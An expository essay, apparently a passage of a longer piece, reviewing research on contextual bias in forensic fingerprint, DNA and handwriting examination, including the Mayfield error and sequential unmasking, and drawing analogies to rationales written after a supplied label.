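$$P(E \mid H, I) \neq P(E \mid H) \quad \text{or} \quad P(E \mid \neg H, I) \neq P(E \mid \neg H)$$

$I$ is relevant if it changes how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, or how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. By this definition the curved surface is relevant but the confession is not, because two prints from the same finger should look alike whether or not its owner has confessed.

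A minority of forensic scientists object, with some justification, that this rule makes examiners less accurate. Gebharter and Sikorski imagine a fingerprint analyst who leans slightly toward a match but hears that a colleague's DNA test found none. DNA analysis is more reliable, so the analyst would be right more often by deferring to it and reporting "no match". The court would then treat the two findings as independent, although the second is partly based on the first. If the DNA result was wrong, the court would have lost the only evidence that might have raised doubts. Using the extra information makes the expert more accurate but the report less useful, which is known as the criminalist's paradox.

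Rationales written after the verdict raise the same difficulty. A hint such as "answer 2 is better" makes an author more likely to defend the right side. But someone who later checks the labels by judging whether the rationales are convincing counts each label twice, once directly and once through a text written to support it. For the date question, where the label was wrong, a fluent rationale written with the hint would have looked like confirmation of the label.

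Under the commission's verbal definition, such a hint is irrelevant because it supports the conclusion without passing through the content of the answers. The formula's result is less clear, but it would count the hint as relevant. An annotator produced the label by reading the answers, so the label is correlated with their content even once the truth of the hypothesis is fixed. Gebharter and Sikorski favor the relevance principle but show that its purely probabilistic form fails in some causal structures, and they propose versions that take causation into account. For labels, the verbal definition seems the better guide.

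The correct result of 475 meters a day is relevant because a reviewer can check the work against it. It can also bias the reviewer, who might read an ambiguous step in answer 2 charitably because the total came out right. A suspect's fingerprint is likewise both relevant and potentially biasing. An examiner can't make a comparison without it, but Mayfield's print led an examiner to see five features that weren't there. Laboratories can withhold a confession, but they can only control when the examiner sees reference material such as the suspect's print.

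### Sequential unmasking

After a meeting in Washington in December 2007, Krane and ten colleagues proposed a way for DNA laboratories to do this. DNA tests examine a set of locations where people differ, and the variants at those locations are called alleles. The analyst first works with the crime-scene sample alone, determining which alleles it contains, estimating how many people contributed to it, and assessing how likely it is that the test missed some of a contributor's alleles (called dropout). They also write down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a possible contributor.

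The analyst then sees the profile of anyone whose DNA the sample should contain anyway, such as the victim of a sexual assault. After accounting for that person's DNA, the analyst again records which alleles would include or exclude someone else, then computes what share of the relevant populations would be included. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles only after recording these figures, and then checks whether any of them fits.

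An example shows why analysts should compute the frequencies before seeing a suspect's profile. Suppose that at one DNA location, 10% of copies in the population are type 12 and 10% are type 15, and that everyone carries two copies. A trace from one person shows a clear 12 and a faint signal that could be a 15 or noise. A blind analyst might record the 12 and leave the other copy open. That record fits everyone with at least one 12, or $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of people.

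An analyst who knows that the suspect has a 12 and a 15 may read the faint signal as a 15. Only $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2\%$ of people have that pair, so the match looks almost ten times as impressive, though the trace hasn't changed. If the suspect had a 12 and a 17 instead, the analyst could dismiss the faint signal as noise and attribute the missing 17 to dropout. Krane and colleagues warn that knowing the suspect's profile can cause false matches and also make the reported statistics misleading.

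The procedure needs someone who knows the whole case, since the nature of a sample may determine how the laboratory should process it. Krane and colleagues give this job to a case manager, who decides what to test and how, and can supervise the work until there is a DNA profile to interpret. A separate analyst then interprets the profile without the background information. The National Commission on Forensic Science describes a case manager who also deals with the police and decides which facts each analyst needs. Small laboratories can rotate the role, and even two analysts can manage each other's cases. Case managers may leak information by accident, so Krane and colleagues also suggest a formal information firewall.

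Krane and colleagues argue that analysts can interpret a difficult sample without a suspect's profile for guidance, because they already do so whenever they search a database with DNA from a crime that has no suspect. Critics objected that nobody had measured how common the bias was in DNA work.

### Limits on changing the record

The procedure let an analyst record a blind reading, see the suspect's profile and then revise the reading without limit, so long as they documented the changes. Several of the same researchers later objected, in *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015), that documentation does not remove the possibility that a change came from bias and "only makes that possibility more transparent". The file shows that the analyst changed the reading after seeing the suspect's profile, but not whether they caught a real oversight or saw what they now expected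 to see.

The Linear Sequential Unmasking proposal restricts changes to the first reading but does not forbid them all, because a reference sample can draw attention to a real mistake. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a share of the whole analysis, or let examiners add to the first reading but not delete from it. In the most fully developed option, examiners state how confident they are in each part of the first reading, for example by marking it green for certain, yellow for less certain or red for questionable.

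An examiner who marked a feature as doubtful can easily justify changing that reading later. Reversing a confident reading is more suspicious, so the laboratory might require a blind review by a second examiner or forbid the change. Recorded confidence also lets the laboratory measure how far readings shift once examiners see the suspect's reference sample. If many features are doubtful from the start, several examiners can read the trace independently and agree on an interpretation before any of them sees that sample.

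These limits are sensible, but not all of them would have prevented the Mayfield error. The five imaginary features seem to have been additions, so a rule that allows additions and forbids deletions would have permitted them. A cap on changes might have caught them. Relying on stated confidence also has a weakness, because an examiner who wants to stay free to revise can mark every reading as doubtful, so a laboratory would have to check how often each examiner's doubtful readings turn out to be wrong.

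Dror and colleagues also sort biasing information into five levels, according to where it comes from:

1. the trace itself
2. the reference samples
3. other information about the case
4. expectations that the examiner has formed from past cases
5. the organization and its culture

Sequential unmasking addresses bias from the reference samples, and case managers address bias from the case information, but neither helps much with the other levels. For example, a handwriting examiner can't study a threatening letter without reading the threat, and an examiner who has seen a hundred matches in a row will expect another one, whatever order the documents arrive in. Dror has since extended the list to eight levels, adding training, personal factors and human nature.

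### Ordering everything else

In 2021, Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka expanded the method so that it could be used without comparing a trace with a reference. A pathologist or a crime-scene investigator often has no reference sample but still receives a lot of information in sequence. The expanded version is also meant to reduce inconsistency, since experts contradict each other and their own earlier readings even when nothing has biased them.

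Examiners still begin with the evidence itself, and the laboratory decides in advance what else they will see and when. It uses three criteria, which *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns into a worksheet. Biasing power is how strongly information pushes the examiner toward a particular conclusion, objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it, and relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners see less biasing, more objective and more relevant information earlier.

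Quigley-McBride and colleagues drew on published experiments to rate common kinds of information. The ratings go up to 5, and a low number is good in every column because they scored subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene sample | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Suspect's sample, compared directly | 4 | 4 | 1 |
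| Rankings from a fingerprint database | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision on the same material | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The suspect's sample is fully relevant but strongly biasing, so the criteria conflict. The rule about starting with the evidence resolves this case, because examiners must study the trace before they see the suspect's sample. Other conflicts require judgment. Dror would normally let examiners see relevant information even if it might bias them, but he allows that information that is only mildly relevant and extremely biasing may deserve different treatment.

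*Operation makalu air crash*, an article on identifying crash victims, gives an example from dentistry. An examiner who hears that a missing passenger had a gap between the upper front teeth may be too ready to see one in the body. Findings from the body can also bias the family's account. If an interviewer asks the family whether the passenger had lost an upper right tooth, the question may shape what they remember. The sensible order is to chart the body's teeth without the passenger's records, ask the family open questions, and only then compare the two.

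Another examiner's decision on the same material is the item in the table most like a supplied verdict. It has the worst possible score for relevance and a high score for biasing power. By forensic standards, then, someone writing a rationale should read the question and the answers, record what they find, and see the label afterwards or not at all. They would see a worked solution after the first reading and before the label.

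Getting the order right may not be enough. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) asked participants to determine the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound, using autopsy findings and information about the circumstances. Participants who had first reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the circumstances, and the order of presentation made no real difference. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since a wound often isn't enough to tell suicide from homicide. The researchers expect order to matter little when the physical evidence is either almost uninformative or decisive. Sequencing would then help mainly with evidence in between, which is informative but still needs interpretation.

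## What experiments on fingerprint examiners found

Fingerprint examiners can mark the exact points they rely on, so researchers can check whether those points change once an examiner sees a suspect's print. Few experiments have done this. Most recorded only the examiners' conclusions, and their results are more mixed than you would expect from the Mayfield case.

### Four stages, and where an answer can enter

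The FBI and many other laboratories examine fingerprints using a method called ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General describes it in *Background for the Office of the Inspector General's Analysis of Fingerprint Issues*.

In the analysis, the examiner studies the trace alone, decides whether it is good enough to compare, and notes the details it contains. The most useful details are minutiae, the places where a ridge ends or splits in two. A gap in the print can make an unbroken ridge look as if it ends, so the examiner checks whether the neighboring ridges close in around the apparent ending, as they would around a real one.

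In the comparison, the examiner puts the trace beside the reference print and checks whether the minutiae agree in type, direction and position, and whether the same number of ridges lies between them. In the evaluation, the examiner decides that the prints come from the same finger (an identification) or from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the result is inconclusive. One difference that the examiner can't explain rules out an identification, but distortion of the print counts as an explanation. In the verification, a second examiner repeats the work.

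Examiners analyze the trace first for the same reason as in sequential unmasking. If a laboratory breaks that order, even the simplest judgment can change. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more likely to call a trace suitable for comparison when a print from a different finger lay beside it than when they saw the trace alone. A story about the case had less effect. Traces that examiners had judged unsuitable mostly stayed unsuitable when they seemed to come from a major case in which someone had already made an identification.

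The result of a comparison can also lead examiners to change their earlier analysis of the trace. At the time of the Mayfield case, some FBI examiners who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect went back and declared the trace to be of "no value". Investigators would then not normally learn that the suspect remained a possible source.

During the comparison, the reference print is the main source of bias, and a database search adds to it by ranking the candidates. Almost anything the examiner knows about the case can influence the evaluation, because the FBI set no minimum number of matching minutiae and let the examiner decide whether to accept explanations for differences. At verification, the second examiner knew that the first had made an identification, but not which features the first had relied on. To confirm the identification, the second examiner wrote "verified" and signed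 and dated the notes. Unlike a labeler who receives a verdict, the second examiner did not have to give reasons.

### Experts who contradicted themselves

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, recruited five experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested within the next year without knowing when. A colleague then gave each expert a pair of prints from the expert's own casework, which the expert had judged a clear match in 2000. The colleague said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed all five matches.

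The experts had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints. One again found a match, three now found a definite non-match, and one decided that there was too little information to tell.

The lack of a control group seems a more serious weakness than the sample of five, which critics object to. Nobody re-examined old matches without the Madrid story, so the experiment can't show how many experts would have changed their minds anyway. Ordinary inconsistency probably doesn't explain four changes out of five, since these had been clear matches. All four changes were also away from identification, the direction the story suggested. The result is good evidence that a false story can make experts abandon a correct conclusion, but much weaker evidence that one can make them identify the wrong person.

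The Madrid story was also extreme, as slides published by the National Academies point out. The slides also describe a second experiment with more ordinary context, which Dror and Charlton reported in *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006). Six experienced examiners each received eight pairs of prints they had judged before. Four changed at least one decision, and most of the changes again moved away from identification. But the examiners stood by most of their 48 decisions, so everyday context seems to have had a much weaker effect than the Madrid story.

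Neither experiment shows whether or how the experts' reasons changed. An examiner who switches from a match to a non-match may have read the minutiae differently, or may have seen the same minutiae but required more agreement between the prints to call a match. The difference matters for overseer data because the written description of the evidence would change only in the first case.

### Verifiers who know the first conclusion

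The nearest forensic equivalent to handing a labeler a verdict is an experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*. Forty-three fingerprint specialists examined the same six pairs of prints, in three groups:

- Fifteen had no information beyond the prints.
- Twelve received a worksheet with a conclusion for each pair, supposedly from a competent examiner.
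- Sixteen received a worksheet that they believed came from an internationally recognized expert working on a real case, with a copy of the official report of his conclusions.

The researchers also ran the experiment with 86 medical students who had no training in fingerprints.

The specialists with worksheets were more cautious than those who had only the prints. They reached fewer definite conclusions and fewer wrong ones, so they were not simply defending whatever conclusion they received. The students were more easily led, and tended to make errors when the worksheet was wrong. Specialists made 4 errors in the experiment and students made 46. There were twice as many students, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

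This is some evidence that experience protects examiners, at least against adopting someone else's wrong answer. The specialists' judgments did move, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the worksheets. With only six pairs and such small groups, the experiment can't rule out a weak tendency to follow a wrong answer.

Another problem in applying the result to labelers is that the specialists could answer "inconclusive", as many apparently did, while an author instructed to write a rationale for answer 2 cannot. Langenburg and colleagues' experiment therefore suggests letting an author decline to support the supplied verdict, which normally counts as a failure in hinted sampling.

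FBI casework looked different from the experiment. The unit chief who reviewed the Mayfield identification told the Office of the Inspector General that he had not had to resolve a refused verification since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications. Most of those identifications were presumably correct, so verifiers should usually have agreed. But an examiner who expects to agree, and who must take any disagreement to a supervisor, also has good reasons not to look hard for grounds to disagree.

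A laboratory can avoid the problem by hiding which answer it expects. In an evidence lineup, the verifier compares the trace with several reference prints, only one of which belongs to the suspect. If the verifier picks one of the others, the laboratory knows the choice is wrong. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments on the method. The first repeated and extended an earlier study in which lineups had neutralized the effect of context on novices. The second found that lineups would reduce incorrect matches even if laboratories used them only for verification, which would cost far less than using them throughout. Langenburg and colleagues found that novices were more suggestible than specialists, so lineups may help specialists less.

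### What examiners changed in their own markings

In the FBI-funded study *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) measured examiners' reasons directly. It is the most informative study on rationales written after the verdict. Each of 170 working examiners received 22 pairs of prints, 17 from the same finger and 5 from different fingers, without knowing the proportions.

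The software first showed examiners the trace. They marked its minutiae, painted each area in one of six colors to show how clear that area was, and judged whether the trace was good enough for an identification, good enough only for an exclusion, or of no value. The software then showed them the reference print, let them revise anything they had marked, and recorded every revision.

Ulery and colleagues counted a feature as moved if the examiner replaced it with another within half a millimeter, about the width of a ridge. They counted any other feature that disappeared as deleted, and any other new one as added. The last three columns below give these changes as percentages of the minutiae that examiners had marked before seeing the reference print.

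| Prints and conclusion | Comparisons | With any added or deleted | Moved | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger, identification | 1,695 | 90.3% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 21.1% |
| Same finger, inconclusive | 554 | 55.8% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Same finger, wrong exclusion | 130 | 40.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers, wrong identification | 1 | 100% | 5.9% | 94.1% | 76.5% |
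| Different fingers, inconclusive | 150 | 23.3% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| Different fingers, exclusion | 427 | 28.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

Examiners who identified a print had nearly always revised their markings of it by the time they finished. Of the minutiae they marked as corresponding between the two prints, they had added 20% and moved another 7% while revising.

The table allows rough versions of both tests for evidence-tracking. When examiners reached no conclusion, they added 14.4% if the prints came from the same finger and 5.1% if they did not. The conclusion is the same in both rows and only the true source of the prints differs, so the additions seem to follow the evidence. The pattern held when Ulery and colleagues looked only at traces they had used in both same-finger and different-finger pairs.

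Even among prints from the same finger, the additions also vary with the examiner's conclusion, falling from 21.1% for identifications to 8.5% for exclusions. Examiners may have rationalized, adding features to support an identification they had already decided on. Equally, finding more matching features may have given them better grounds for an identification. The study can't separate these explanations because the examiners reached the conclusions themselves rather than being given them.

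When the reference print comes from the right finger, nearly any feature an examiner copies from it will be a real feature of that finger, so the markings will look well founded even if those features aren't visible in the trace. Similarly, invented reasons can go unnoticed when a hint is correct, and only a wrong hint exposes them.

Examiners made more additions where the trace was hard to read. In their identifications, additions came to 39% of the original minutiae in areas they had painted as unclear, against 16% in clear ones. The reference print may have influenced what examiners saw in the unclear areas, but they could also have found more there simply by looking again. Examiners also changed minutiae in clear areas in 72% of identifications, which is harder to explain because "clear" meant that they were certain which minutiae were there. The median clarity rating from several examiners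 predicted changes better than an examiner's own rating did, so a rule that limits later changes by the examiner's stated confidence may work poorly.

Identifications could depend heavily on the added minutiae. Examiners made 140 identifications on eight or fewer corresponding minutiae. In 93 of these, the examiner had added at least one of the minutiae after seeing the reference print, and 85 rested on fewer than six that the examiner had marked before seeing it.

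A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and thought most of them reasonable. Some participants had noticed a feature early but hadn't thought it worth marking, or had been sure that a ridge ended but not exactly where. The panel was more worried when changes made up for a careless first analysis or, occasionally, when an examiner marked a feature that nobody could have detected without the reference print. Unfamiliar software probably also inflated the number of changes, as did habits from casework, since some laboratories have examiners mark just enough features to justify going on to the comparison.

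The study also lacks an important control condition, in which examiners looked at the trace a second time without any reference print. Some of the additions must come from spending more time on the trace, but extra time alone can't explain why matching references prompted so many more additions than non-matching ones.

#### When marking the reasons changed the conclusion

One result suggests that having to write down reasons can affect the verdict. In a study that asked examiners to mark corresponding features, they sometimes identified traces they had first judged good enough only for an exclusion. When the reference print came from the same finger, they identified 26% of these traces, compared with 1.8% in an earlier study that didn't ask for markings. On 83 pairs that appeared in both studies, the figures were 24% and 3%, so different prints don't explain the gap. Ulery and colleagues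 suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that marking the correspondences in detail led examiners to see more potential for an identification.

These first judgments are unstable. When researchers retested examiners several months after the earlier study, the examiners changed 45% of their "exclusion only" ratings. But instability alone should produce similar changes whether or not the reference print matched, and examiners raised the rating in 27.2% of cases when it matched and in 2.1% when it did not. They made no wrong identifications from these traces, and nearly all their identifications had support from at least one other examiner. So here, working closely with the reference print in view led examiners to correct conclusions they might otherwise have missed, much as defenders of verdict-first rationales would hope.

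#### The one wrong identification

The single wrong identification looks very much like rationalization. The examiner had marked 17 minutiae on the trace. After seeing the reference print, they deleted 16, moved the other one and added 13. They also repainted the clarity map, deleted minutiae from areas they had called clear, and added new ones in areas they now called clear. They rated the comparison easy. Ten other examiners compared the same pair; eight excluded it and two found it inconclusive.

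That examiner usually worked this way. In 16 of 22 comparisons they kept none of their original minutiae, and they deleted 7.5 per comparison, against a median of 0.7 across all examiners. Ulery and colleagues found that other examiners sometimes made extensive changes before reaching correct identifications, so a heavily revised file is a poor predictor of error. They suggest watching for examiners with unusually high rates of change, which seems the better use of the data. Of the 170 examiners, 32 made half of all deletions. For prints from different fingers, the identity of the examiner explained 42.8% of the variation in the net number of minutiae added, and the pair of prints explained 0.5%.

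### The features in the Mayfield case

In the Mayfield case, this kind of revision favored a reference print from the wrong finger. The errors were not limited to the five features that didn't exist. Terry Green, the first examiner, had encoded seven minutiae for the database search before he saw Mayfield's print, and afterwards he changed five of them. He reinterpreted three splits as ridge endings and one ending as a split, and he moved another ending down by one ridge. Every change made his reading of the trace more like Mayfield's print.

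Once the FBI had Daoud's prints, investigators could check both versions against them. Green's original reading was correct for four of the five features he changed, so those revisions made his account of the trace less accurate. The fifth change happened to fix a mistake, as he had originally encoded a split where Daoud's ridge ends. Of the ten real minutiae on his final chart, he had the type right for only three.

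Green told investigators that when he compared prints, he routinely ignored his earlier encoding and looked at the trace afresh. This meant that he never had to ask why his first reading had been wrong, and a blind record does little good unless the examiner has to explain any departure from it.

The examiners also relied on much finer details, such as pores and tiny dots between the ridges. The FBI's later charts cited seven of these as matching Mayfield's print, and none of them corresponds to anything on Daoud's finger. The unit chief had found one pair of dots very persuasive. They appear in a rolled print of Mayfield's finger from his military service, but not in a flat print from the same day or in one from his arrest as a teenager. Other fine details in the trace didn't match Mayfield's print, and there is no evidence that the examiners thought these needed explaining.

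The examiners had explanations for some of the larger differences. The upper left of the trace matched nothing in Mayfield's prints, so they attributed it to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. Two points were 1.52 millimeters apart on the trace and 1.09 millimeters apart on Mayfield's print, and Green attributed this to the finger slipping or twisting. But other distances differed in opposite directions along the same axis, which slipping doesn't explain well. The Office of the Inspector General found the explanations "individually plausible" but concluded that together they "required too many rationalizations".

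Even this history is partly a reconstruction. FBI policy did not require examiners to record the differences they noticed or how they explained them, so investigators had to ask the examiners, who by then knew they had been wrong. They may have come up with some of the explanations only after learning of the error.

It is less certain that knowing the first conclusion misled the other examiners. The official verifier waited to see Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, which suggests that he took care, but he declined to be interviewed and had not written down his reasons. The unit chief admitted that respect for his two colleagues had biased his informal review. Investigators didn't find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure, partly because Kenneth Moses, the court-appointed expert, had made the same mistake without any pressure from FBI colleagues. But Moses later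 described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so although he was independent of the FBI, he evidently knew its conclusion.

The FBI later tightened its rules. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Office of the Inspector General, describes a procedure that requires examiners to finish and document their analysis before looking at any known print, and to separately document any later data that differ from it. Under this procedure, Green could still have made all his changes, but a reviewer would have seen that most of the original reading was gone.

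### What the large accuracy studies add

Fingerprint examiners seldom make false identifications in tests, as critics of forensic bias research can fairly point out. A 2011 study by the FBI and the nonprofit Noblis found a false-positive rate of 0.1%, according to the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. The examiners missed 7.5% of true matches, so they erred far more often from caution than from overconfidence.

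The 2011 figure didn't fully address a worry raised by the Mayfield case, that a search of millions of prints returns the ones most like the trace, including the closest wrong ones. A member of the panel that reviewed the Mayfield error had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had started with a computer search. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) therefore used reference prints that came from searches of the FBI's database. Each of 156 examiners received 100 pairs of prints (To and Cuellar, 2026, *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*). The false-positive rate was 0.29%, about three times the earlier figure. Closer non-matches would be expected to raise the rate, but the two studies also differed in their examiners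 and prints.

Results from another set of test prints tend to support the same conclusion. The forensic research center CSAFE (2025) reports no false identifications among 373 prints. Examiners found no match for 41% of the prints even though the correct finger was in the database, mostly because the prints were of poor quality. When the search returned the correct candidate, they missed it only twice.

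These figures make it unlikely that biased comparison often leads to false identifications in ordinary work. They are weaker evidence about examiners' reasons, because accuracy studies of this kind score only the conclusion, not how the examiner reached it. An examiner who copied five minutiae from the right person's print would be scored as correct. In Ulery and colleagues' study, which recorded the markings, examiners revised them in nine out of ten identifications but made only one false identification in 578 comparisons of prints from different fingers.

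## What experiments on DNA and handwriting examiners found, and how strong the evidence is

DNA testing has a better reputation than fingerprint comparison. Thompson (2012), in *Forensic DNA Evidence*, recalls its promoters claiming that a test gives either the right result or no result. This is nearly true for a good sample from one person, but much less true for a mixture of several people's DNA, and the main experiment on bias among DNA analysts used a mixture.

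### Why a DNA mixture leaves room for interpretation

At each location a laboratory tests, a person has two alleles, which may be identical. The equipment draws a chart with a peak for each different allele it detects, so one person produces one or two peaks. Suppose two people left DNA and the chart has peaks at 12, 14 and 15. One person might have a 12 and a 14, and the other either a 12 and a 15 or two copies of 15. Six such combinations fit the chart, and at this location the analyst can't rule out anyone whose alleles are all among the three.

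That count assumes that every peak is real and none is missing. *Mixture interpretation* (Budowle, Onorato and colleagues, 2009) lists shared alleles and stutter among the complications. Stutter is a small false peak that the copying process creates beside a real one, usually one unit shorter. If the peak at 15 is tall, a small peak at 14 could be stutter, or it could come from someone who left very little DNA. Alleles can also go undetected, and the number of contributors may be unclear. An examiner who has seen a suspect's profile can use it to decide each of these points. Budowle and colleagues want laboratory guidelines to guard against inferences drawn from a reference sample, such as the suspect's.

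### Seventeen analysts and one real case

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used a DNA mixture from a gang rape case in the US state of Georgia. One attacker had accepted a plea bargain and named other men, who denied taking part. State law barred his testimony without corroboration, so even an inconclusive DNA result would probably have kept it out. The analysts in the case reported that they could not exclude one of the named men as a contributor.

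Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory, with an average of about nine years' experience. These analysts also received the technical details and the profiles of the victim and three suspects, but not the story. Twelve excluded the man in question, four called the result inconclusive, and one agreed with the original report.

The contrast is striking, but only two analysts had worked on the original case, according to BlueSci (2012), a science magazine. If they reached a single joint conclusion, there are 18 conclusions in all, two of which are "cannot be excluded". Even if the story made no difference, the original conclusion would be one of those two by chance 2/18, or 11%, of the time. If the two analysts judged independently, there are 19 conclusions, three of which are "cannot be excluded", and the chance that both of theirs would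 be among those three is 3/171, or under 2%. Colleagues on one case seldom work completely independently, so 11% seems the more realistic figure.

The disagreement among the 17 makes it even harder to infer bias. They worked in the same laboratory, followed the same guidelines and knew nothing about the plea bargain, yet they split three ways. Analysts evidently read this mixture differently even without that context, so the original two may have been more inclined to include people, or may have followed different guidelines from the 17.

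Laboratories differ even more than colleagues do. Dror and Hampikian cite work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which laboratories interpreting identical charts gave match statistics from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in 1.2 quadrillion. In another NIST exercise, 108 laboratories judged a three-person mixture that did not contain the suspect's DNA. According to a press report reposted in CSIDDS's *Forensics examples of errors in DNA casework* (2015), 70% thought the suspect might be in the mixture, 24% found it inconclusive, and 6% correctly excluded him. The crime was invented, so nobody was under pressure to support a real prosecution. If most laboratories can wrongly lean toward inclusion without that pressure, an inclusion in a real case is weak evidence that background information about the case biased the examiners.

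Dror and Hampikian concede that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework, and claim only that the context may have influenced the original analysts. Their experiment is good evidence that interpreting DNA mixtures involves subjective judgment, but only suggestive evidence of bias. It does not establish which analysts were right, because nobody knows for certain whether the man contributed to the sample. It also did not test the main concern of sequential unmasking, because all 17 analysts had the suspects' profiles.

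### Drawing the target after the shot

Thompson addressed that concern in a 2009 article, *Painting the target around the matching profile*. He compared some DNA interpretation to the Texan in an old joke who shoots at a barn, paints a target around the bullet hole and calls himself a sharpshooter. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile can, in good faith, decide what counts as a match in a way that includes the suspect.

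An invented example with four DNA locations shows how this works:

| Location | Alleles in the trace | Suspect A | Suspect B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 12, 13 | 10, 13 | 12, 13 |
| 2 | 16, 17 | 16, 17 | 16, 19 |
| 3 | 8, 9, 11 | 8, 11 | 9, 11 |
| 4 | 21, 24 | 21, 22 | 21, 24 |

Suspect A's profile fits the trace everywhere except location 4, where the trace has no 22. An analyst who expects A to match might decide that the 22 dropped out, treat location 4 as inconclusive and rely on the other three. If the police had arrested B instead, the same analyst might set aside location 2 after deciding that the 19 dropped out there. Either decision would look reasonable in a report, because alleles do drop out.

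The trouble is in the statistics. Suppose that 30% of people would fit the trace at any one location by chance. The analyst has three matching locations and reports that $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of people would fit as well as A does. But an analyst who will excuse a misfit at whichever location it occurs would include

$$0.3^4 + 4 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7 = 8.4\%$$

of people, about three times as many. The figure of 2.7% would be right if the analyst had set aside location 4 before seeing anyone's profile. A laboratory could also allow one misfit as a general rule, so long as it reported 8.4%.

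The arithmetic holds for any analyst, but it doesn't show how often analysts behave this way. Quigley-McBride and colleagues note that Thompson's article is not a controlled study. Similar cases do exist. Kukucka, in *Combating Confirmation Bias*, describes Barry Laughman, who confessed to raping and murdering an elderly neighbor. The rapist had type A blood and Laughman had type B. A chemist came up with theories to explain the mismatch instead of treating it as a reason to doubt the confession, and Laughman spent 16 years in prison.

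Someone who writes a rationale after the verdict has the same freedom, usually with fewer rules to limit it. If the label favors answer 2, the writer can cite accuracy, completeness, brevity, tone or layout, whichever supports that label. Suppose that each of these five criteria is equally likely to favor either answer, independently of the others. The probability that at least one supports a given verdict is then $1 - 1/2^5$, or about 97%. Every statement in the rationale could be true even if the choice of criterion depended entirely on the label.

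### Handwriting and the forged checks

The oldest experiment in this literature is Miller's *Bias among forensic document examiners* (1984), with twelve participants. All twelve compared the signatures on three forged checks with samples of suspects' handwriting. Six received samples from one suspect and information suggesting his guilt, while the other six received samples from three suspects and no such information. None of the suspects had written the signatures.

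In the first group, four participants wrongly identified the suspect, one was undecided and one correctly eliminated him. In the second group, all six eliminated all three suspects. The sample is tiny, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the two conditions had no effect, all five participants who failed to eliminate the suspect would fall in the first group less than 1% of the time. A bigger problem is that Miller changed the background information and the number of suspects together, so either could have caused the difference. The second group had something like an evidence lineup, which may reduce errors by itself.

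The undecided participant's rationale was that the suspect's known handwriting showed signs of disguise. The suspect hadn't written the checks, so disguise wasn't needed to explain the differences between the samples. Those differences were evidence of his innocence, but the participant used them as a reason not to clear him.

The participants' qualifications are disputed. Lewis (2016), in *Minimizing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Document Examination*, calls them slightly trained college students and notes that professional standards require two years of full-time training. But Krane and colleagues had already replied to a similar objection, using details that a colleague obtained from Miller. All twelve were part-time students, but four were court-qualified document examiners working for police agencies and the other eight had finished their training. Two of the four examiners were in the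 first group, and both reached the wrong answer. One identified the suspect, and the other was the man who suspected disguise. Lewis's criticism of the sample size is still valid, but describing the participants as "college students" is misleading.

Kukucka and Kassin (2014), in *Do confessions taint perceptions of handwriting evidence?*, isolated the effect of background information more cleanly. Some participants read a case summary in which the defendant had confessed and later recanted, while others read one without a confession. Those who knew of the confession were more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the defendant and the culprit had the same handwriting. In a second experiment, participants rated the samples both before and after reading the summary, and the confession again had an effect, so an initial blind rating evidently didn't protect them. But none of the participants were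 document examiners, so the result is about how people in general read ambiguous handwriting.

### What qualified document examiners did

Later work tested professionals, with more mixed results. In a 2014 study that Lewis summarizes, Mara Merlino and colleagues told 49 document examiners and 43 laypeople what another person had concluded about the signatures they were reviewing, which is close to supplying a verdict. The examiners stuck to their original judgments more than the laypeople did when the signatures were genuine or forged, but less when people had disguised their own signatures. Merlino and colleagues called this tentative evidence of bias and warned that some participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted.

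In a larger experiment, examiners made more than three times as many errors when they looked at the questioned signature first, as standard practice recommends, than when they started with known signatures. Merlino, Dahir and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures*, had 85 professional examiners judge whether 20 questioned signatures were genuine or forged. In half of the comparisons, examiners saw the questioned signature alone and then beside six known signatures. In the other half, they saw the known signatures alone first. They were right 81.0% of the time when they started with the questioned signature (161 errors in 849 decisions) and 94.8% of the time when they started with the known ones (44 errors in 849 decisions).

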